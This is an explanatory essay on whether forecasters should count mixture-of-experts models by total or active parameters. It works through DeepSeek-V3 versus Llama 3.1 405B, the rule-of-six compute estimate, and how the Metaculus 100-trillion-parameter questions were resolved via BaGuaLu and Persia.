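# Whether dense and mixture-of-experts models should be counted alike in AI forecasts

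## How dense and mixture-of-experts models differ, and what can be counted

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, also called a sparse model, is a neural network that stores many parallel blocks of parameters (experts) and uses only a few of them on each piece of input. A dense model uses essentially all its parameters every time. The difference matters because many AI forecasts are based on a model's size or the computation used to train it. These are closely tied in dense models, but an MoE model can do the same amount of computation as a dense model while storing ten or twenty times as many parameters. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether to measure its size by all its parameters or only by those it uses on each piece of input.

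### One token's path through a layer

A parameter is one of the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises the vector through a stack of layers. It then predicts the next token from the final vector. The error of these predictions is called the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

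Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then multiplies each token's vector separately by large matrices of parameters. The feed-forward part holds most of the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model of 2024, has 126 layers, and the feed-forward part of each consists of three matrices of 16,384 by 53,248 numbers. That comes to 2.6 billion parameters per layer and about 330 billion in all, or four-fifths of the model, and every token passes through all of them.

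An MoE model keeps the attention part and replaces the feed-forward part with a set of smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks among them. The best-documented large example is DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert that every token uses.

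Suppose a token's vector, 7,168 numbers long, arrives at such a layer. The router holds one vector of the same length for each of the 256 routed experts. It multiplies the token's vector with each of these, number by number, adds up the products, and squeezes each sum into a score between 0 and 1. The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of the eight scores by their total, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The token's vector then goes through the eight chosen experts and the shared one, and the layer combines the results:

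output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

Here u is the token's vector, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are their weights. The layer doesn't run the other 248 experts for this token. The next token may go to a different eight, and the next layer has its own router for the same token.

Routers can end up sending most tokens to a few experts and very few to the rest. DeepSeek counters this by adding a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts are chosen, not their weights. It also has some bearing on counting, because a total parameter count would be a poor description of a model if it included hundreds of experts that no token ever reached.

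### Total parameters, active parameters and the sparsity ratio

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. The sparsity ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters, which is 1 for a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, so its sparsity ratio is about 18.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters in each layer, which shows where both numbers come from. One expert has 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in an MoE layer hold 11.3 billion, and the nine that a token uses hold 396 million. Those nine are exactly the size of the ordinary feed-forward part in each of the model's first three layers, which DeepSeek left dense. A token therefore requires about the same arithmetic in either kind of layer, although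 the MoE layer stores about 29 times as many feed-forward parameters.

The experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but only 23 billion of the 37 billion that are active for each token. The other 14 billion or so active parameters are mostly in the attention parts, which every token uses in full, and they lower the sparsity ratio from 29 for the experts alone to 18 for the whole model. Two MoE models with the same number of experts can therefore have rather different sparsity ratios.

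Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills about 1,250 gigabytes. Active parameters determine the arithmetic per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in an analysis of how companies serve such models that active parameters alone do not determine what a model costs to run. A chip has to read parameters from memory before it can multiply by them. When an operator wants fast answers and so processes few tokens at once, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, and the MoE model loses the advantage of its low active count.

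### Training compute and the rule of six

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. It can be estimated from the number of active parameters.

To pass a token's vector through a matrix, a model multiplies each parameter in the matrix by one number in the vector and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations make 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, counts the operations in Llama 3's matrices the same way.

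Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It runs through the layers in reverse order and performs two calculations at every matrix. The first multiplies the matrix by the error signal from the layer above and so produces the signal for the layer below, at 2 FLOP per parameter. The other multiplies the error signal by the vector that entered the matrix on the way forward. This yields the adjustment for each parameter, and adding it to the adjustments from the other tokens brings the cost to 2 FLOP again. Forward and backward passes together take 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP:

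training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

An expert that the router does not select for a token takes no part in the forward or backward pass for that token, so the formula uses active rather than total parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this formula to a list of open models, and the larger model does not always have the higher compute estimate. Trinity Large, a sparse model with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, comes out at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, comes out higher, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its makers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

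The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, at the 8,000-token length Meta used for most of its training, this would add at most about 8 per cent. The rule also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek reports that the later stages of training DeepSeek-V3 took less than 5 per cent of the chip hours.

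### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B make a convenient pair. Both date from 2024, one sparse and one dense, and their makers published the figures that the rule needs. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta on 15.6 trillion, so the amount of data is nearly the same, even if the two companies split text into tokens a little differently. The estimates are:

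- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta itself reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, the chip hours allow a rough check of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimate. Over 2.66 million chip hours of pretraining, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion on its own chips, so the estimate is at least plausible.

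DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama has 11 times as many active parameters and took about 11.5 times as much compute to train. A forecaster who ranks the two by size therefore has to say which measure they are using.

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored similarly on several tests, and where they differed much, DeepSeek-V3, the sparse model, was usually ahead. DeepSeek tested both base models (the versions with pretraining only) in its own framework. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, Llama had a slightly lower loss, 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1 and Llama 84.4. DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead in mathematics, with 61.6 against 49.0 on MATH, and in programming, with 65.2 against 54.9 on HumanEval. Llama did better on RACE-High, a reading comprehension test, with 56.8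 against 51.3. The chat versions scored almost the same on MMLU, 88.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6 for Llama, and Meta's own report also gives 88.6 for Llama.

This result can't all be credited to sparsity, because DeepSeek had also raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, trained the chat version partly on output from R1, its separate reasoning model, and chosen the test framework. The comparison does show that a mixture-of-experts model can match a dense one on broad measures with a tenth of the training compute. Measuring how much of that reduction in compute comes from the architecture requires controlled experiments and the scaling laws, or fitted formulas for loss, that researchers derive from them.

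Meta says it chose a dense design over a mixture-of-experts (MoE) one to keep training as stable as possible, and the concern had some basis. DeepSeek's report on its next generation of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes sudden jumps in the loss that its engineers traced to extreme values in the MoE layers. Routing seemed to make the problem worse. Two countermeasures controlled it, although the company says it does not fully understand why they work.

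### The large open models of 2026

Since then DeepSeek has made its models sparser. Its V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026), lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. The French company Mistral has also made its models sparser. Mistral (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 3. Its October 2026 successor has about one trillion total and some 52 billion active parameters, and each token uses four of 128 experts plus a shared one, according to the model card cited in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian news report.

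| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | about 52 billion | 19 |

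A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count can grow much faster than the arithmetic it does per token, as happened between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro. V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer, and each token uses six of them plus the shared one. The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that the experts in one layer hold about 25 billion parameters, more than twice as many as in V3, while the experts each token uses hold 460 million, only a sixth more than in V3. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. Llama 3.1 405B, which is two years older and has a quarter of the total parameters, took about four times as much compute to train.

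Sources differ even on a model's total parameter count. The technical report lists 284 billion parameters for V4-Flash, while the model card lists 285 billion. For the version of V4-Pro that DeepSeek released in August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) lists 1.65 trillion, including an attached module that speeds up text generation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, notes that the new model card lists 1.7 trillion, up from 1.6 trillion for the preview. Part of the difference probably comes from whether the module is counted. Such differences would be too small to notice on a chart covering several years, but they could affect a forecasting question with a sharp threshold. The question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is settled, would have to cover such add-ons.

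### Forecasts that use these counts

In milestone questions, forecasters predict whether, or by when, someone will build a model above a stated size, such as 100 trillion parameters in one well-known question. For trend lines, they plot the size or training compute of notable models against release date and extend the curve. DeepSeek-V3 bends that curve upwards if counted at 671 billion parameters and downwards if counted at 37 billion. Comparisons with the brain usually match a model's parameters against synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or its arithmetic against an estimate of the brain's. Compute thresholds appear mostly in regulation, and forecasters try to predict which models will cross them, and when. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took a very large amount of computation. Training Llama 3.1 405B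 took more than ten times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3.

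## The 100-trillion-parameter forecast and the sparse model that passed it

Matthew_Barnett (2020) opened the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on 22 February 2020 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. The threshold was about 67,000 times the 1.5 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-2. The 203 people who made forecasts arrived at a community forecast of 90 per cent. The question resolved Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before its deadline.

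Although the early Yes looks like a success for the forecasters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open models of 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a sixtieth of the threshold. The Yes makes sense only given what researchers had done with 100 trillion parameters by March 2022.

### BaGuaLu and its three model sizes

The resolution most likely rested on BaGuaLu, a software system for training mixture-of-experts models on a Chinese supercomputer. Ma, He and colleagues (2022), in *BAGUALU*, reported that it could train models with up to 174 trillion parameters. They presented the paper at a conference on parallel programming on 5 April 2022, eight days after the question resolved. The evidence is circumstantial, but the date and size fit. Metaculus also later opened a second question restricted to dense models, which would have been an obvious response if a sparse model had settled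 the first.

The work covers models of three sizes, and its claims get weaker as the models get larger. The researchers trained a 1.93-trillion-parameter model in an initial test, according to The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence*, a news report on the paper. The abstract states that BaGuaLu "can train" 14.5-trillion-parameter models at more than one exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. For 174-trillion-parameter models, it states only that the system "has the capability to train" them and gives no speed. The abstract reports no loss or test score at any size.

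Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported that Chinese scientists "train AI model with 174 trillion of parameters". The Decoder wrote that BaGuaLu could soon be used to train the first models beyond 100 trillion, implying that nobody had yet done so. On that reading, the Metaculus question should have stayed open.

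A system may be capable of training a model that no one has trained, because memory and arithmetic set separate limits. At two bytes each, 174 trillion parameters take up 348 terabytes, and training needs several times more memory for the adjustments to the parameters and the running averages that guide them. Spreading this data over a supercomputer is a serious engineering problem. Solving it lets the machine carry out a training step, but a useful model needs a great many steps.

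If the 174-trillion-parameter model had the same sparsity ratio as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33, it would have about 5.3 trillion active parameters. By the rule of six, one training step on a million tokens would then take 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about half a minute at one exaFLOPS. A full run on the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 16 years on the whole machine. Developers in 2022 trained on far less text, and a sparser model would need less arithmetic per token, so a shorter run was conceivable. Even so, the researchers could have shown that the system worked at this size without coming close to fully training a model.

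### Persia, the earlier candidate

Another system had reached 100 trillion parameters four months before the question resolved. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes software developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also known as Kwai, for training recommender models, which predict, for instance, whether a user will click on an advertisement or watch a video.

A recommender of this kind consists of a table and an ordinary dense neural network. The table has a row of numbers for every user, video, place or other item with an ID. For each training example, the model looks up the rows for the IDs in it, joins them to any other inputs, such as images or sound, and passes the result through the network, which makes the prediction. Training adjusts the numbers in both the table and the network, so all of them are parameters in the usual sense, but each example uses only the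 table rows for its own IDs.

In Persia's largest test, the table held 100 trillion parameters and the network 12 million. Ignoring the few rows each example uses, the sparsity ratio is about 8 million, compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. By the rule of six, the network needs about 72 million FLOP per training example, compared with about 220 billion per token for DeepSeek-V3.

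The 100 trillion parameters didn't come from real data either. Lian and colleagues started with a public set of 44 million advertising records, for which the table needs 540 million parameters, and enlarged it with random IDs. At 128 numbers per row, the final table has about 780 billion rows. Even if every record referred to a hundred different rows, one training pass would reach at most 4.4 billion of them, about half a per cent, and leave the rest at their starting values.

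The researchers called this a capacity test. Training speed stayed stable up to 100 trillion parameters, and Persia ran 2.6 times as fast as a version that kept all its machines in step. They reported no accuracy at that size. The largest model with a reported accuracy had 2 trillion table parameters and was trained on 3 billion records of Kwai users' activity. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 72.63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

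Persia is a deep learning system, so the question's title, read literally, covers it. But the question stayed open for another four months. Whoever resolved it may not have known of Persia, or may not have accepted a lookup table filled with random IDs.

### What counts as a parameter, and what counts as trained

| System | Total parameters | What its makers report |
|---|---|---|
| Persia, real data | 2 trillion | accuracy on user behaviour |
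| Persia, synthetic IDs | 100 trillion | training speed only |
| BaGuaLu, middle size | 14.5 trillion | training speed above one exaFLOPS |
| BaGuaLu, largest size | 174 trillion | capability to train |

If every stored number counts as a parameter and a few training steps count as training, Persia passed the threshold in November 2021. If lookup tables are excluded and a system only has to be capable of training the model, BaGuaLu passed it in the spring of 2022. If "trained" means that someone completed a run and measured the result, neither system qualifies on this evidence. Counting only active parameters would make the threshold even harder to meet.

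Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, ran into the same problems with a market called *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, which asked about the end of 2025. One comment gives the publicly known record as 10 trillion, held by M6-10T, a model that Alibaba trained in 2021. Another mentions Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so people were still discussing and betting on the question well after Metaculus had resolved its own by accepting that a model of more than 100 trillion parameters existed.

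One trader asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of Llama 2 into a mixture-of-experts model that uses two of them at a time, then train the result a little. The answer was yes, provided the total reached 100 trillion parameters. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies would have 98 trillion, and about 30 more would reach the threshold. The model would have about 140 billion active parameters, a third as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone with enough storage could pass the threshold this way, though the copies would add almost nothing to what a single Llama 2 had learned.

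Another participant pointed out that a model exists as soon as its parameters have starting values, before any training. The Metaculus title includes the word "trained", which rules out untrained models, but it doesn't specify how long a model must be trained, or on what.

### The dense-only question

In January 2023, Metaculus opened its narrower version, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters*, which kept the size and deadline of the original. The community forecast was 28 per cent in December 2024 and again in July 2025. By November 2025, with less than two months to go, it had dropped to 15 per cent.

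The question was due to resolve on 1 January 2026, and No is by far the more likely outcome. The Decoder lists a dense Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters among the largest models of early 2022. Llama 3.1 405B came out two years later and was smaller. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would be about 250 times the size of Llama and would need 250 times the compute to train on the same amount of text, or 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A computer running at one exaFLOPS would take about 300 years to train it. Given this, even a 15 per cent chance looks high, although some of it may come from old forecasts that nobody had updated.

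The word "dense" probably explains much of the difference between 90 and 28 per cent, since a sparse design lets a developer add parameters without adding much arithmetic. But the two figures also come from different years and different groups of forecasters. The original question ended in 2022 with 203 participants, while the dense one had only 32 when it stood at 28 per cent. Between those two forecasts, developers also shifted from making dense models larger to training them on more text. Isolating the effect of the word would have required asking the same people both questions on the same day.

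The word "dense" also does not settle what counts as "trained". A single step on a million tokens would take a dense 100-trillion-parameter model 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or ten minutes at one exaFLOPS, if the computer had enough memory. If one step counted as training, a demonstration could have resolved the dense question Yes too. In the Manifold discussion, one trader bet on No because a useless model of that size would be too large to build as a joke and a useful one was unlikely to be profitable. That reasoning is even stronger for a dense model, but it is a judgement about what people will bother to build, and the resolution criteria should work even if someone builds one.

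### The largest model before 2030

A third question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), is still open. It asks for the size of the largest model trained before 2030. During 2025, the community estimate from 51 forecasters moved between about 930 and 1,030 trillion parameters. In one reading, the range around the estimate was 190 trillion to about 7,000 trillion.

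The question's title doesn't limit it to dense models, or even to deep learning, so a literal reading includes a recommender's lookup table. If the people who resolve the question accept BaGuaLu's largest size, the answer is already at least 174 trillion parameters. The lower end of the forecasters' range is just above that figure. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if many of them treated BaGuaLu as the current record.

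If a forecaster counts only finished models, the largest is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its 1.6 trillion parameters would have to grow about 600-fold to reach the community's estimate of 1,000 trillion. Growth of about sixfold would be enough for a forecaster who starts from BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. A median that combines these two views is hard to interpret, because the forecasters may agree about where AI is heading and differ only about which past system set the record. For the same reason, the community's estimate should not be used to project the growth of dense models or of training compute.

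### Wording that removes the ambiguity

Other questions show that a sentence or two can prevent most of this. The Manifold market *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) specifies total parameters and counts only models that are "pretty good", giving 100 trillion random weights uploaded to the internet as an example of what it excludes. "Pretty good" is vague, but it would exclude an untrained model and probably Persia's synthetic table.

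A definition can also specify how to count experts. *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters in the Top General*, also on Manifold, counts every expert that could be active in any pass through the model. Confusingly, it calls the result "activation parameters", although in a normal mixture-of-experts model this is the total parameter count. A forecaster who relied on the label alone would have counted about an eighteenth as many parameters for DeepSeek-V3 as the definition does.

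A question can define "trained" by stating the amount of training. Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models trained* (2021) asks about the learning curve of models with 100 trillion parameters after 100 trillion tokens of data, which rules out a model trained for only a few steps on a supercomputer. For a dense model, this implies 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Metaculus scheduled the question to resolve in 2050. It doesn't specify whether all the parameters must be active, which could change the compute by a factor of 20 or 30 at the sparsity ratios of current models.

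Good wording can't make up for missing information. RyanBeck's (2022) question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, resolved as Ambiguous in January 2025. For the Manifold market on 100 trillion parameters, the creator promised to use the best available estimates and poll researchers at the leading laboratories if a model's size was undisclosed, which at least tells forecasters in advance whose judgment will decide the outcome.

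### No evidence about capability

The forecast question's Yes resolution in March 2022 doesn't count against the idea that larger models are more capable, though it can seem to because nothing remarkable followed. Neither BaGuaLu's abstract nor Persia's capacity test reports what a model with more than 100 trillion parameters could do. The Decoder wrote at the time that only training such models would show whether capabilities continued to grow with size.

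We would learn just as little from a No on the dense question. Dense models with 100 trillion parameters might be extremely capable but too expensive, or developers might have found cheaper ways to get the same results. The answers to the two questions mainly reflect the costs of storing and using a parameter. Neither question could have tested a 2020 expectation that a particular ability would appear at 100 trillion parameters.

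## The case for counting every parameter alike

The simplest method is to count every parameter a model stores, whether the model is dense or sparse. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón did this in 2021 for 139 systems built since 1952, including neural networks, support vector machines and statistical translation programs. They believed the resulting dataset, presented in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, was the largest public dataset of model sizes. They chose parameter counts partly because earlier research had linked size to performance, and partly because the counts are easy to find or to work out from a description of the architecture. They planned to add training compute later.

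### Arguments for the total

A model's total parameter count is well defined. Anyone who has a published model's files can add up the sizes of its matrices without knowing how the developers trained it or what text it will process. Published totals sometimes differ, as they do for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of its add-on module, but only by a few per cent.

Counting active parameters involves more decisions than counting all of them. Every language model, including a dense one, begins by looking up a token's vector in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. It uses only that token's row, so a strict active count would leave out most of the table. If a router could send difficult tokens to more experts than easy ones, the model wouldn't have a single active count.

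Training also adjusts all the parameters, including those that most tokens never reach. With even routing, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes 8/256 of the training tokens, or about 460 billion. That is a lot of text, and every parameter in the expert can store some of what is learned from it. After training, the operator has to keep all the experts in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token.

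Counting every parameter alike is also arguably fairer to forecasters. Someone who predicted in 2020 that developers would soon reach 100 trillion parameters, because they would find a way to add them with little extra compute, understood the field better than someone who expected only larger dense models. Excluding sparse models afterwards would penalise the better forecaster. It would also make later questions harder to forecast, since people would have to guess which designs a referee might reject. Metaculus avoided this problem by letting the first result stand and opening the dense-only version as a new question ten months later.

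This argument seems right about how to settle a question, but it doesn't tell us what the answer means.

### Synapses as parameters

The figure of 100 trillion attracted attention because it is a common estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes a simple model of how a synapse works. When a spike, or brief electrical pulse, reaches the synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Learning changes this strength, much as training changes a parameter.

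Carlsmith cites a 1999 estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who assumed about a thousand connections per neuron and arrived at 100 trillion in all. The true number may well be higher, and Carlsmith uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a narrower range of 180 to 320 trillion synapses, based on a rough extrapolation from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex has 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion in total. It takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 per cent of its energy. The whole brain would therefore have 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use.

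Other figures give a different result even for the neocortex. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying this by the paper's figures for the area and thickness of the neocortex gives about 330 trillion synapses, slightly more than AI Impacts' highest estimate for the whole brain.

Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain also depend on the counting method. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Many estimates skip the halving. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the number of neurons between 61 and 99 billion. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and with or without the halving, the total could be from about 30 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

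This 33-fold range is as wide as the gap between total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Forecasters who agreed on how to count a sparse model could still disagree by that much about how many parameters it needs to match the brain. Liu and Jiang (2022) wrote in *Dive into Big Model Training* that BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters "even rivals the number of synapses in a human brain". By AI Impacts' estimate, BaGuaLu has slightly fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and by Lennie's figures it has about half as many as the neocortex alone has synapses.

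### Idle neurons and idle experts

The brain is sparse too, in that few of its neurons are strongly active at once. Google's *Introducing Pathways*, which describes a planned AI architecture, argues for sparse models by contrasting dense models, which activate the whole network even for a simple task, with people, who rely on a small fraction of their neurons.

Lennie used the brain's energy supply to estimate this fraction. He calculated how much energy the human neocortex has left for spikes after its other needs, and divided that by the energy each spike uses. This gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal consists of ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send such a signal at a time.

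Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, reject this estimate because it relies on the energy used per spike in cold-blooded animals, whose neurons use more than ours. However, Lennie attributes only about 39 per cent of a spike's energy to moving it through the neuron. Most of the rest goes to its effects on the neurons that receive it. Even if moving the spike took no energy, the share of strongly active neurons would stay below 1 per cent.

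In *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a higher average of about one spike per second per neuron. At that rate, 99.9 per cent of neurons are still silent in any given millisecond. They include mixture-of-experts models among the artificial systems that save computation in a similar way.

The similarity in sparsity between brains and mixture-of-experts models supports comparing synapses with total parameters. A synapse count includes synapses that are idle at a given moment, so it would be inconsistent to leave out a model's idle experts. But the similarity is weak evidence that an expert's parameters are worth as much as synapses, because neurons can fire in a vast number of combinations, while DeepSeek-V3's router switches whole blocks of 44 million parameters on or off.

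### What a synapse count leaves out

A synapse count also doesn't measure training. A network with 100 trillion parameters matches Kurzweil's figure equally well after one training step or after trillions of tokens. Carlsmith points out that the hardware to run an AI system is not enough without the hardware and data to train it. His example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

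Knowing the connections doesn't necessarily reveal how a brain works either. Carlsmith gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Researchers have had a map of these connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

More synapses also don't always mean more ability. AI Impacts quotes a Wikipedia estimate that a three-year-old has about 1,000 trillion synapses and an adult 100 to 500 trillion. If we counted synapses as we count parameters, the child would be at least twice as large a model as the adult. These second-hand numbers may be far off, but any decline in synapses during childhood would show that a person can become more capable while losing connections.

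### Gwern's objection

Google's sparse models GShard and Switch Transformer stood out on the 2021 chart of model sizes. In an online discussion of the dataset, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that mixture-of-experts models use "much weaker" parameters than dense ones. He proposed plotting FLOP, or perhaps training FLOP per parameter.

Sevilla asked whether the parameters were weaker because of lower numerical precision or because of sparsity. Gwern replied that it was sparsity. His rough guess was that Switch might store 1.3 trillion parameters but use only 20 billion on any input, whereas OpenAI's dense GPT-3 could use nearly all of its 175 billion. On these figures, Switch is about seven times as large as GPT-3 by total parameters and a ninth as large by active ones. In his view, parameters that don't run can hardly contribute to the result. He also suspected that sparse models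 memorise more and form fewer abstractions, but called this speculative.

Epoch AI had included a similar caution with the dataset, noting that developers use far less compute per parameter to train mixture-of-experts models than dense ones. For example, in the 2024 pair, Llama 3.1 405B took about 9.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per parameter to train, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 4.9 × 10¹², a nineteenth as much.

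Gwern is right about any single token, but a model's answer usually contains many. If DeepSeek-V3's routing were even and random, a layer would use half its routed experts within 22 tokens and 96 per cent within 100, about the length of a short paragraph. Routing on real text is less random, so this probably takes longer. Still, most of the stored parameters can contribute to a long answer, though not all of them at the same time.

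Some parameters in dense models also do nothing for a given input. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a parameter multiplied by zero has no effect on the result. Zhou and colleagues list skipping these multiplications as another way to exploit sparsity. This argument is weaker for recent language models, most of which use smoother functions that seldom output exactly zero.

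The best evidence against the strong version of Gwern's objection is that adding experts lowers a model's loss even when the arithmetic per token stays about the same. That couldn't happen if the extra parameters contributed nothing. But the loss falls less than it would from enlarging a dense model by the same factor, so "weaker" seems a fair description.

The choice of count matters when people extend trends. In the discussion of the Manifold market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, one trader listed 117 million parameters for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and concluded that the count had grown tenfold per generation. The listed counts actually grew 13-fold, 117-fold and 10-fold. The GPT-4 figure is unofficial and assumes a mixture-of-experts design. If GPT-4 had the same ratio of total to active parameters as DeepSeek-V3,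 which is 18, it would have 100 billion active parameters, fewer than GPT-3.

### Tables, recommenders and merged copies

Word embeddings use an even smaller share of their parameters at a time than mixture-of-experts models do. They are tables that assign a vector to each word, so they grow with the vocabulary. A table with a million words and 300 numbers per word has 300 million parameters, but the model uses only 300 of them for any one word. According to Epoch AI, such tables are one reason why language systems had more parameters than systems in other fields even before the recent growth in model sizes. Gwern made the same objection to embeddings as to experts.

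The largest system in Epoch AI's dataset was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters. Recommenders like this one and Persia keep nearly all their parameters in lookup tables. If every parameter counts alike, this system, which dates from 2021 or earlier, is more than seven times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI warned that its sample leaned towards models that developers had built to test how large a model could be, so a chart of record totals may mostly reflect how hard developers tried to set records.

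Carlsmith avoids a similar problem in his estimates for the brain by assuming that a computer has enough memory to make full use of its arithmetic, but not the extreme amount that a giant lookup table would need. With unlimited memory, a system could store answers instead of computing them, and its parameter count would be a very poor measure of how much it computes.

The 1,400 merged copies of Llama 2 that the Manifold trader asked about have a different flaw. Their parameters take part in matrix multiplication, and the original model was properly trained, but the copies repeat one another. At two bytes per parameter, they would fill about 196 terabytes. Before any further training, a program could rebuild them all from a single 140-gigabyte copy, so they would hold little more information than that copy despite having room for much more.

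A tighter definition can remove each of these cases. One rule would count a parameter only if the model multiplies it by numbers computed from the input. This excludes word embeddings and almost all of a recommender's parameters, because the model only copies rows from the table, but it keeps the experts and the merged copies. A second rule would require developers to train all the counted parameters from random starting values on a stated amount of data. This excludes the merged copies but not the recommender, which a company can train on its users' real behaviour.

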